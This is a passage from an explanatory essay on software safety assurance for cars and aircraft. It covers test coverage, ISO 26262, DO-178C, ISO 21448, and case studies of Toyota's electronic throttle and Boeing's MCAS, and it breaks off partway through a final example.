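Tests 1 and 2 differ only in speed, tests 1 and 3 only in the driver's hands, and tests 3 and 4 only in the fault. If the programmer had typed "or", tests 2 and 3 would fail. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, so a tester could try them all. Twenty conditions have more than a million, but MC/DC could need as few as 21 tests.

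Even full MC/DC can't reveal missing code. Suppose another requirement limits the steering request to 3 newton-metres and the programmer forgot about it. If the testers used a request of 2 newton-metres, all four tests would pass, and coverage would still be full because the code has no line for the limit. Tracing would expose the gap, since the requirement would have no code or test linked to it.

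The requirement may also be wrong, as it was for the smoke alarm. A requirement to switch off automated steering in a fast-moving car when the driver's hands are off the wheel could leave nobody steering, and only validation could find that problem.

Unit tests like these are also too narrow to find errors between components. One component might send speed in miles per hour to another that expects kilometres per hour, and both would pass their own tests. Engineers use integration tests to find such mismatches, and system tests to run the whole product. After each change, they repeat some earlier tests, called regression tests, to check that they haven't broken something that used to work.

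### The same tools applied to learned components

Version 4.0 of Automotive SPICE added five processes for machine learning. Four cover the model's requirements, architecture, training and testing, and the fifth covers data management. All five reuse the methods for ordinary software but apply many of them to data, because there are no hand-written driving rules to examine.

For a network that keeps a car in its lane, the requirements would describe the data as well as the behaviour. They might list the weather and road conditions in the operational design domain and how often each should appear in the data. Engineers then trace the training data to those requirements. In ordinary software, they can trace a requirement to the function that implements it. If a network is required to drive in rain, they can find the rainy recordings meant to train it for that, but not the weights that handle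 rain. VDA QMC accepts that the architecture description may not need to cover individual neurons.

Reviewers can read the training program like any other code and check samples of the data for wrong labels. They also look for bias in how the data was collected. A supplier that records only in sunny regions will have little footage of rain. If cars send back only the clips in which the network had low confidence, the mistakes it made with high confidence may never reach the training set.

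Testers use recordings that were not used to train the network. Automotive SPICE requires this separation because a network could do well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. It also requires a test of the version that goes into the car, which may differ from the one engineers trained on more powerful computers. The model's developers use "validation" to mean tuning the training settings, so a "validated" network may not have been validated in the usual engineering sense.

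A single score on the test data can hide a serious weakness. If 100 of 10,000 test images show fog, and the network gets 50 of those and 150 of the others wrong, it is right 98% of the time overall but only 50% of the time in fog. Automotive SPICE deals with this by having testers define scenarios, such as sunny weather on a gravel road, and decide how often each appears in the test set. But testers can only count the conditions they thought to define. The test data also become less useful as developers repeatedly choose the version that scores best on them, because this gradually adapts the network to those particular recordings.

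Recorded drives can serve as regression tests. Engineers run the new version on old camera footage and compare its steering with the old version's or the human driver's, as the developers of the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot do. With ordinary software, an unexpected difference in output usually means a fault. A retrained network gives slightly different outputs almost everywhere, so engineers have to decide how large a difference matters and whether it is an improvement.

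Replay also cannot show whether the new network would correct its own steering errors or make them worse. If the network steers 20 centimetres further left than the original driver did, the next frame still shows the road from the original position. A simulator can move the car in response, but then the images are at least partly artificial.

Quality management, peer review and testing all produce evidence about a learned controller, and a supplier that skips them probably has a worse product. But most of that evidence is about the recordings, and the evidence about the network itself consists of test results. A code reviewer can reason about untested inputs by reading the rule that would handle them, but reviewing a dataset doesn't let anyone do this for the network.

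### What poor process can prove: the Toyota dispute

The dispute over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars raised the question of how far evidence about code and process can explain a single failure. Drivers complained that their cars sped up on their own. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat, but some drivers and their lawyers suspected the electronic throttle.

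NHTSA asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of software, according to the trade-blog post *unintended accelleration* (2011). The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes their methods. They ran several static-analysis tools and compared the code with Toyota's own coding rules, NASA's rules, and 35 rules from MISRA, a widely used set of coding rules for car software. They also checked parts of the logic with mathematical models and simulated the throttle control.

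Michael Kirsch, a principal engineer at NASA, said in a U.S. Department of Transportation statement that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations in Toyota vehicles. But the team wrote in its report that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur", though the team did not consider the electronics a likely cause. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes the passage.

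A report for Safety Research & Strategies (2011) criticised NASA's study as too narrow because it considered only how the system could open the throttle without the driver's input and without recording a fault code. The blog post *NHTSA-NASA Study of Unintended Acceleration in Toyota Vehicles* (2011) reports that NASA's team advised using several tools because, in its experience, no single technique reliably catches every weakness.

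Toyota's code was disputed again in an Oklahoma court in October 2013. Jean Bookout had been driving a 2005 Camry in 2007 when it sped off a highway exit and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Two software experts, Michael Barr and Philip Koopman, testified against Toyota. Koopman criticised the company's development practices and its use of roughly 10,000 global variables, which are values that many parts of a program can change. Barr said that the software could use 94% of a memory area, compared with Toyota's estimate of 41%, and that the area might overflow and corrupt nearby data.

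Barr also said the fault could happen if corrupted memory stopped the program task that controlled the throttle and ran several of the safety checks. The throttle might then stay open with no check left to close it. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in tests on real cars, the driver lost control of the throttle.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Jurors in a civil case need only find a claim more likely true than not. Nobody showed that the task had stopped in Bookout's car, and a fault of that kind could vanish when the computer restarted.

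The evidence of poor process was still relevant because it made undiscovered defects more likely and weakened any argument that Toyota's own checks would have caught them. It could also show that the company had been careless, regardless of what happened in this crash. Barr's failure mechanism was more direct evidence because it showed that the software could fail in roughly the way the driver described.

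Evidence of weaknesses in the software couldn't identify the cause of a particular crash, because most cars with the same software never sped out of control. The jury needed evidence from the crash itself to tell a software fault from a trapped pedal or a driver's mistake. Bookout's lawyers pointed to long skid marks, which they said she made by pulling the parking brake. The marks supported her account of trying to stop, but they couldn't show whether or where the code had failed.

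## What safety standards and certificates add

The steering function in the coverage example passed every test even though its programmer had forgotten to limit the torque to 3 newton-metres. That omission could be fatal in a car designed on the assumption that the driver can overpower the steering. ISO 26262 adds steps meant to catch such mistakes and has independent people check that the engineers carried them out.

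### One requirement through ISO 26262

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the Part 6 process as a V. Engineers work down one side from safety requirements to architecture to the design of each unit. They then work up the other side, testing the units, then the assembled software, and finally whether the software meets the original requirements. Automotive SPICE follows much the same process, but ISO 26262 requires more at each step.

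Suppose a lane-centring system has an ASIL D goal of preventing excessive steering. One safety requirement under that goal might be that the software must request no more than 3 newton-metres of steering torque in either direction, and must reduce that request to zero within 20 milliseconds of detecting a fault. The requirement inherits ASIL D, and the engineers link it to the goal.

In the architecture, engineers put the limit in a small component just before the software that drives the motor, so that no request can bypass it. They also have to consider other software on the same computer. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical manufacturers' association, lists three ways one program can interfere with another: overwriting its memory, disrupting its timing or corrupting its communications. If a fault in the map display changes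 the stored limit from 3 to 300, the limiter is useless. One defence is to store the number twice, the second time with every bit flipped, and compare the copies before using it. At ASIL C and D, engineers typically use hardware that stops a program from writing outside its own memory.

The team then analyses how the architecture could fail, which quality management alone doesn't require. For example, the limiter might run late or receive a torque in the wrong unit. For each dangerous failure, the team changes the design, adds a requirement or argues that the existing design already handles it.

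Next, a programmer writes the unit:

```
def limit(request):
    if request > 3:
        return 3
    if request < -3:
        return -3
    return request
```

Tests with requests of 5, −5 and 1 give the right answers and achieve full branch coverage. They also achieve full MC/DC, because each decision has only one condition. But a faulty calculation elsewhere can produce NaN ("not a number"). Both comparisons are false for NaN, so the limiter passes it to the motor software. A programmer who writes defensively would reject any input that isn't an ordinary number. If the programmer doesn't, a fault-injection test, in which testers feed in corrupted values, could expose the mistake.

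During integration, engineers run the limiter with neighbouring components and check that it still meets the 20-millisecond deadline when the processor is busy. Finally, they test the complete software on the car's controller against the safety requirement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that ISO 26262 explicitly requires evidence about individual software components, so a description of the process is not enough.

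### How the methods change from A to D

Tables in Part 6 grade each method by ASIL. "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. Guides from the certification company exida and the toolmakers AbsInt, Rapita Systems and LDRA reproduce some of the rows below:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
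| Control-flow and data-flow analysis of the architecture | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification of the architecture | o | o | + | + |
| Defensive implementation (2011 edition) | o | + | ++ | ++ |
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |
| Comparison of a design model with its code | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Fault-injection test | + | + | + | ++ |
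| Resource-usage test | + | + | + | ++ |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program has a stated property. Statement coverage becomes less important at the higher levels because branch coverage includes it. The standard sets no minimum coverage percentage, but Parasoft, another toolmaker, describes 100% as the norm for safety-critical software. A company may use a method that isn't in the tables if it explains why.

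For QM software, the standard requires none of this. A good QM supplier will still write requirements, review code and run tests, and might use any method in the table. At ASIL D, the supplier also has to produce:

- safety requirements that trace back to a hazard
- a safety analysis of the software architecture
- evidence that lower-rated software can't interfere
- results from the highly recommended methods, or a reason for using others
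- grounds for trusting the compiler and other tools
- a safety case, with an independent audit and assessment.

Following coding rules doesn't always improve the code straight away. exida published an engineer's account of spending three years removing violations of the MISRA coding rules from a car project. The first run of the checking tool produced thousands of warnings, and seven rules, including one about comment style, accounted for half of the violations. The team fixed the easy violations quickly. Some of the harder ones involved conversions between number types, and in a few cases developers who didn't understand the problem made changes that led to wrong results. The engineer still recommends the rules, because the finished code was easier to test and maintain.

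### Who checks the work

ZVEI describes three kinds of checker. Reviewers, who are usually other members of the project, examine individual documents and pieces of code. An auditor, perhaps from the quality department, checks that the team follows the processes in its safety plan. The safety assessor uses both sets of results to judge whether the product has achieved functional safety. The assessor also examines the safety case, the argument that connects the evidence to the safety goals.

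ISO 26262 also requires "confirmation reviews" of the most important documents. Part 2 sets how independent each checker must be:

| Check | QM | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety case | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |

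At I0, the standard recommends the check but doesn't require it, and anyone who does it should not be the author. At I1, someone other than the author must do the check. At I2, the checker must come from outside the team and report to a different immediate manager. At I3, the checker's department must be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and authority over the product's release.

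The hazard analysis needs the most independent review even when its result is QM, because a mistaken QM rating would remove all the later safety checks.

### What a certificate covers

Even I3 doesn't require an outside company. A large carmaker can have its own assessment department, as long as the developers' managers don't control it. According to ZVEI, ISO 26262 is not an EU or United Nations regulation, and carmakers don't need it for type approval.

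Suppliers follow ISO 26262 anyway because most of their contracts require it. ZVEI adds that a German carmaker may have to pay compensation if it can't prove it used state-of-the-art methods, and that only a judge can finally decide whether those methods included the standard. The association therefore advises companies to treat compliance as necessary, but warns that it isn't generally sufficient for product safety.

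A supplier that wants a certificate can hire a company such as exida, TÜV Rheinland or TÜV SÜD. Synopsys' *Meeting ISO 26262 Software Standards*, for example, advertises a TÜV SÜD certificate for the company's static-analysis tool. ZVEI reports that there is no established scheme for qualifying assessors, and that carmakers don't expect assessment companies to have a particular accreditation. Carmakers rely on the assessor's experience and reputation.

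The scope of a certificate for an operating system might read, to invent an example: "Kernel version 2.2 for processor family X, as a safety element out of context, up to ASIL D under ISO 26262:2018, subject to safety manual version 1.4." Each part limits the claim. Version 2.3 would need further assessment. "Safety element out of context" is the standard's term for a component built to assumed requirements. The safety manual lists what the customer must do, such as switching on memory protection, and a customer who ignores it is using the product outside the certificate's scope.

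### The aircraft equivalent

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, lists objectives that a developer must achieve and mostly leaves the choice of method open. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the number of objectives at each level of its predecessor, DO-178B. The current standard has slightly different totals:

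| Level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | DO-178C objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 71 | 30 |
| B | 65 | 69 | 18 |
| C | 57 | 62 | 5 |
| D | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In DO-178C, level A adds only two objectives to those of level B, MC/DC and a check on machine code that doesn't correspond to anything in the source code. The number of independent checks increases much more, from 18 to 30.

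Besides making tests thorough, MC/DC can reveal requirements that lack detail and code that serves no requirement. Rushby explains that engineers must write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. They can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code's branches. Any code that the tests never reach may be doing something nobody asked for. A tool that generated tests directly from the code could achieve the same coverage without revealing either problem.

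The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is more involved in software safety than car regulators are in ISO 26262. It approves specialists who work for the manufacturers and review the software at several stages of development. Rushby accepts that this can look like a conflict of interest, but argues that an insider may know the system better than a visiting inspector. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because many dangers come from unexpected interactions between systems. The maker of an aircraft operating system can reuse its evidence from one project to the next, but it can't get FAA certification for the operating system alone.

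### Bringing in existing software

Most companies reuse some existing software, and older code may have been developed without any safety standard. ISO 26262 offers a process for qualifying such components. Engineers write a specification of what the component must do, how it behaves when something goes wrong, and its known defects, then test the component against it. The qualification applies only to the unchanged component in the stated use.

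Another option is a "proven in use" argument, which relies on the component's record in the field. If dangerous incidents happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). The standard requires 70% confidence that the rate is below its limit, so engineers need enough hours to bring that chance down to 30% when λ is at the limit, which gives *t* = 1.2/λ. For ASIL D the limit is one incident per billion hours, so the component needs 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would take four years to reach this.

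The conditions in those four years also have to match those of the new use. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. It starts on 1 March 2016, runs perfectly for 35,040 hours, and fails the next day. They also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996. Engineers had reused software that worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path, which produced a number too large for the software to handle.

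ISO/PAS 8926, published in 2024, provides another framework for existing software that was not developed to ISO 26262. It is relevant to Linux, which many carmakers already use for media screens and would like to use more widely. Thousands of people contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by sending proposed changes to public mailing lists, where maintainers and anyone else can criticise them. A new kernel version comes out roughly every two months with more than 10,000 changes.

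Linux's supporters can point to this open scrutiny and to how widely it is used. The kernel has probably had more expert readers than any certified competitor. But nobody derived it from a set of safety requirements, so an assessor has little to check the code against. Approving each change also doesn't show that Linux will always meet a deadline, and the earlier studies of code review suggest that many reviewers' comments concern readability. Frequent updates are also a problem because a certificate applies to a particular version.

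Companies are therefore adding the missing evidence afterwards. The Linux Foundation started the ELISA project in 2019 to develop shared methods for this, and Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, began working with exida in 2021 towards an ASIL B certificate for cars. Elektrobit, a car-software supplier, uses a smaller, separate program to supervise Linux in its design, so that less depends on Linux itself. NASA faces a similar problem, and Tashakkor (2024), in *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA*, considers how the agency's software engineering requirements apply to the Linux kernel.

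Open review at most supports the claim that the code has few ordinary bugs, and none of these efforts treats it as a replacement for a safety process. Aviation is under similar pressure, and according to Daniels and Tudor, its standards bodies have told a committee to write guidance on open-source software and service history.

### Whether higher levels mean fewer faults

The extra work at higher levels is worthwhile only if it leads to fewer dangerous faults. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), by Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ, contains one of the few published comparisons. Analysts who used static analysis to check military aircraft software found no significant difference between the anomaly rates of level A and level B code.

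They found much larger differences between programming languages. Programs in C typically had 26 to 167 anomalies per thousand lines of code, compared with 25 for Ada. SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for mathematical checking, had 4. Only about 1% of all anomalies had safety implications.

Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams that did the analysis, disputes the conclusion about levels. In the mailing-list post *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) says that the data came from the Lockheed C-130J and that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification. The worst program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The official reviewing the program rejected it, and another company supplied a replacement. The anomalies also included spelling mistakes in documents.

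Daniels wrote from memory more than twenty years later, but he had seen the work firsthand. If he is right, we can learn little about finished software from German's comparison. Even if he is wrong, the comparison would be a weak test of the standard, because level A had only one more objective than level B in DO-178B. Comparing level A with level D, or ASIL D with QM, would be more useful.

In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) reported that nobody had published the defect rate of level A software or measured the differences between the five levels. He proposed taking an open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, and having one team verify it to level D. A second team would verify it to level C, then B, then A. Counting the defects found at each stage would show how many more the extra work uncovers.

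Daniels and Tudor describe a smaller experiment comparing methods on car software, a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which researchers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six functions. Human reviewers found all 48, as did people using two tools. One of the tools, which is based on formal methods and made by Tudor's company, also revealed an error that nobody had planted, and its user finished 60% to 80% faster. The trial suggests that more rigorous methods can save time, but it can't show that they find more of the planted errors, because everyone found all of them.

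### Integrity levels and failure rates

IEC 61508 limits the failure rate of safety functions at each level. For software, the level determines which methods the developers use, but nobody has to measure how often the finished software fails. Developing software to level 4 therefore does not show that it achieves the level 4 rate.

Aviation has the same gap between the failure rate expected and the evidence required. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby shows how this number may have been calculated. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, and none should occur in the life of the fleet, each failure must have a probability of about one in a billion per hour. But the objectives in DO-178B concern whether the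 software is correct, and it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should imply a particular failure rate.

Rushby builds on work by Bev Littlewood and others to suggest a connection. Software is "perfect" in their sense if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. For software that responds to separate demands:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Careful development reduces the first probability on the right, and testing can put a limit on the second. Rushby estimates from known incidents that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If testing has reduced the second probability to one in a thousand, the chance that a level A program is imperfect could be about one in ten thousand. He admits that the calculation is simplified, but the result is still much less reassuring than one in a billion.

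Critics have drawn different lessons from this uncertainty. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, question the assumption that software built to higher levels is less prone to critical failures. They want developers to provide direct evidence that each dangerous software failure is absent, sufficiently rare or safely handled. For the steering limiter, a calculation of its longest possible running time would be direct evidence that it can't respond too late. Records of the engineers' training would only make that calculation more credible.

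Defenders reply that the best standards never claimed to guarantee a failure rate for software. Daniels and Tudor note that DO-178C warns against inferring a failure rate from a software level. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but none for software. Daniels and Tudor also argue that formulas designed for hardware can mislead when applied to software, because software doesn't wear out and its faults tend to cluster.

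This is a good answer to anyone who treats ASIL D as a measured reliability, but it leaves open whether ASIL D software is safer than ASIL B software, and by how much.

### The service record

The strongest evidence for DO-178C comes from aircraft in service. There were about 27,000 commercial jets in 2022. Daniels and Tudor found no passenger flight on which an aircraft was destroyed because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. They conclude from nearly 30 years of experience that the standard is sufficient for its purpose.

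Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive. They object that relying on it is itself a statistical argument, although Daniels and Tudor reject much of the statistical approach to software. The record could support a claim about the next aircraft before it enters service only if someone showed that most systems achieved the target rate and that the standard was responsible.

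They also think Daniels and Tudor dismiss measurement too broadly. The software that can shut down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor only had to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, because the plant had other protections. Engineers eventually showed by statistical testing that the software met this requirement.

Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, add that careful developers might produce both the paperwork and the safe software. Several participants at a workshop they organised thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard. Even so, a standard could keep out incompetent companies or give an assessor the power to demand a better design.

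Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a sensor failed on each and software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Daniels and Tudor leave these crashes out of their count because the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe. They acknowledge this and call requirements the weak link. By their own account, the record supports DO-178C as a way to make software match its specification, but gives much less support to the claim that certified software is safe.

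Aviation's safety record is not enough evidence that ISO 26262 works for cars. Rushby attributes aviation's success partly to slow technical change, a small number of experienced companies and thorough investigation of accidents. Car technology changes faster, and the industry has many more suppliers. Van Eikema Hommes points out that electronic faults in cars may leave no physical evidence, so investigators may not be able to tell which crashes the software caused.

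## What each category shows about intended behaviour

Quality management and safety certification both consist mainly of checking that software meets its requirements, although safety standards demand stricter checks. If a requirement describes unsafe behaviour, software that meets it is still unsafe.

Safety standards go further than quality management here. The hazard analysis leads engineers to write requirements that a customer might never ask for, such as a limit on steering torque. ISO 26262 also requires safety validation, in which the team checks that a real vehicle meets the safety goals. For the lane-centring function, test drivers might hold the wheel while the motor pushes as hard as the 3 newton-metre limit allows. If some of them can't keep the car in its lane, the limit is too high, even though the software enforces it correctly.

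This validation leaves a large gap because the safety goals come from a hazard analysis that covers malfunctions but not mistakes a network makes without malfunctioning. The standard also requires safety goals only for hazardous events with an ASIL, so the team has nothing to validate for events rated QM.

### What Boeing specified for MCAS

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) says this broke a rule about how the controls must respond to the pilot. Boeing couldn't solve the problem by changing the aircraft's shape, so it added the MCAS software.

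The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original design of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If a single sensor showed too high an angle while the pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

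The pilot could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly.

### How the hazard became "major"

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Aircraft makers classify such failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and Boeing rated this one "major" during normal flight. In Boeing's analysis, a major failure could make the aircraft harder to control, remove some redundancy or give the crew more work.

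Hampton and Daniels explain that, because of that choice, the failure had to have a probability of no more than one in 100,000 per flight hour. A single device can usually achieve this, so Boeing didn't need a second sensor to meet the target. They add that the software had to meet level C, the middle of DO-178C's five levels. At that level, Boeing didn't have to analyse in detail how the failure of each component, such as the sensor, would affect the aircraft. The FAA also would not normally take part in software audits, and Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency would oversee the work.

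The classification depended on pilots responding correctly, much as a low ASIL can depend on an attentive driver. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, correct it with the switches and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing expected crews to deal with a malfunction within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). But in a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

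Boeing's simulator tests also made the failure easier to recognise than it would be in flight. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they didn't simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement. On a real aircraft, the same fault made the control column vibrate to warn of a stall and triggered alerts about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews therefore had several confusing problems to solve instead of the one fairly clear problem given to the test pilots.

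Boeing later increased the maximum stabiliser movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the change in a simulator and that the hazard classification stayed the same, but Hampton and Daniels write that Boeing did no further simulator testing of the hazard. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that it found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the low-speed change. Boeing may have run the simulator sessions without updating the written analysis.

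JATR also found that Boeing had considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because it assumed the crew would undo each movement before the next. If the crew undid only part of each movement, the remaining parts would add up.

### The accidents and the investigations

On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few activations, and all 189 people aboard died.

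The sensor readings on the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 differed by 59 degrees. The crew switched off the stabiliser's electric controls, as the procedure required, but couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They appear to have switched the electric controls back on, and MCAS activated again. The crash killed 157 people.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew switched off the electric controls and landed safely. That is some evidence for blaming the pilots, but even that crew went through several activations first, and the captain briefly switched the controls back on. Relying on the pilots' response worked on only one of the three flights, so it was a poor substitute for a second sensor.

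Indonesia's investigators also found that the design and certification of MCAS "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control", as quoted in the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

JATR found that Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of angle-of-attack sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so adding MCAS couldn't raise its rating, and Boeing didn't update the analysis. It therefore missed that MCAS had made a lesser fault, a single false reading, much more dangerous.

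### A faulty requirement and a coding fault

More software testing would probably not have revealed the problem with MCAS, because the software met its unsafe requirements, as Daniels (2020) argued in the mailing-list thread *Correctness by Construction*. The software was required to push the nose down when the angle of attack passed a limit. A tester would enter a high angle, see the required command and record a pass.

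The same aircraft also had an ordinary fault. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn its crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Hampton and Daniels report that a supplier, while fixing a related problem, accidentally made the warning work only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing's tests missed the mistake, which affected more than 80% of the fleet, including both aircraft that crashed.

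| | MCAS | Sensor-disagreement warning |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Push the nose down when the sensor in use shows a high angle | Warn every crew when the sensors disagree |
| Actual behaviour | As intended, even when the reading was false | Warned only crews with the optional display |
| Result of a test against the requirement | Pass | Fail on an aircraft without the display |
| Repair | Change the requirement | Make the software match the original intention |

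Repairing MCAS required new rules, whereas repairing the warning only required Boeing to restore the original design. The FAA (2020) lists the MCAS rules in its summary of the review that returned the aircraft to service: MCAS must use both sensors, activate only once each time the angle becomes high, and leave the pilot enough control to counter it.

A more serious hazard class might have prevented the crashes by changing the design of the whole system. A "catastrophic" rating would probably have led to a second sensor, a closer study of component failures and more attention from the FAA. JATR believed that FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design. The extra software checks at level A would only have confirmed that the software met the same bad requirement. The safety process could have worked if it had started with realistic assumptions about the pilots.

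### Hazards without a malfunction

MCAS caused harm because a sensor gave false readings, and a hazard analysis is supposed to consider such faults. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards that arise when no part has failed.

Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which can take two forms. In an *insufficiency of specification*, the developers left something out or asked for the wrong thing. For example, they might require a car to follow white lane markings and forget that yellow ones replace them at roadworks. In a *performance insufficiency*, the requirement is right but the technology isn't good enough to meet it, as when a camera can't detect the markings against a low sun.

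A weakness of this kind may do no harm until the car meets a *triggering condition*, such as the roadworks or the low sun. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for analysing errors in automated driving, describes how the condition makes one component produce a dangerously wrong output, such as a misplaced lane boundary, which then contributes to dangerous behaviour by the whole car.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises these definitions as circular. The standard explains hazardous behaviour in terms of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, but defines both of those by their contribution to hazardous behaviour. Engineers can still use the terms to discuss an example, but the circularity matters more when they measure risk, because two teams could count different numbers of triggering conditions in the same recordings.

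ISO 21448 divides the situations a car might meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a test car swerves at yellow roadworks markings, which nobody had considered. The discovery moves that situation from area 3 to area 2, but the car is no safer yet. The team might then retrain the network or stop the function from operating near roadworks. If tests show that the change works, the situation moves to area 1.

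Area 3 is harder to deal with because nobody can list the situations in it. Engineers can look for new ones through road tests, simulation and reports from cars in use, and can estimate how often surprises still occur.

### How much risk is acceptable

The team also has to set a limit on how much risk may remain, which ISO 21448 calls an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for doing this. The team could require that the new system be at least as safe overall as what it replaces, or that its benefits outweigh any new risks. It could also reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or require that the system add very little to people's ordinary risk of death.

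These principles can lead to different decisions. A function that prevents a hundred crashes and causes ten new ones passes a test of overall benefit. It might still fail the "reasonably practicable" test if a cheap extra sensor would prevent most of the ten.

The team derives validation targets from the criterion, which it can check in simulation or on the road. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. If a million cars each drove 15,000 kilometres a year with the function on, they could have 15,000 such events a year and still meet that limit. An undesired event need not be a crash, so the team has to define it before anyone can judge the limit.

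Risk estimates also have to account for situations that tend to occur together. Suppose drivers spend 10% of their time in rush-hour traffic and 2% facing a low sun. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 0.2% of the time. But rush hour often falls near sunrise or sunset, so half of the low-sun driving might be in rush-hour traffic. The combination would then make up 1% of driving time, five times the first estimate. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that engineers have to account for this dependence to argue that a hazard is rare.

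ISO 21448 covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out, but still depends on people being able to describe safe driving. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard treats hazard analysis as a process of repeated experiments, yet assumes that developers can produce a complete enough specification before they release the car. That is plausible for a function limited to well-marked motorways, but much less so for a car driving in a city.

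### A QM function with a SOTIF hazard

In February 2026, Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm published an example in which the two standards lead to different conclusions. The example is a Level 2 function that steers while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It should operate only on certain roads, such as motorways, and perception software helps determine whether the car is on such a road.

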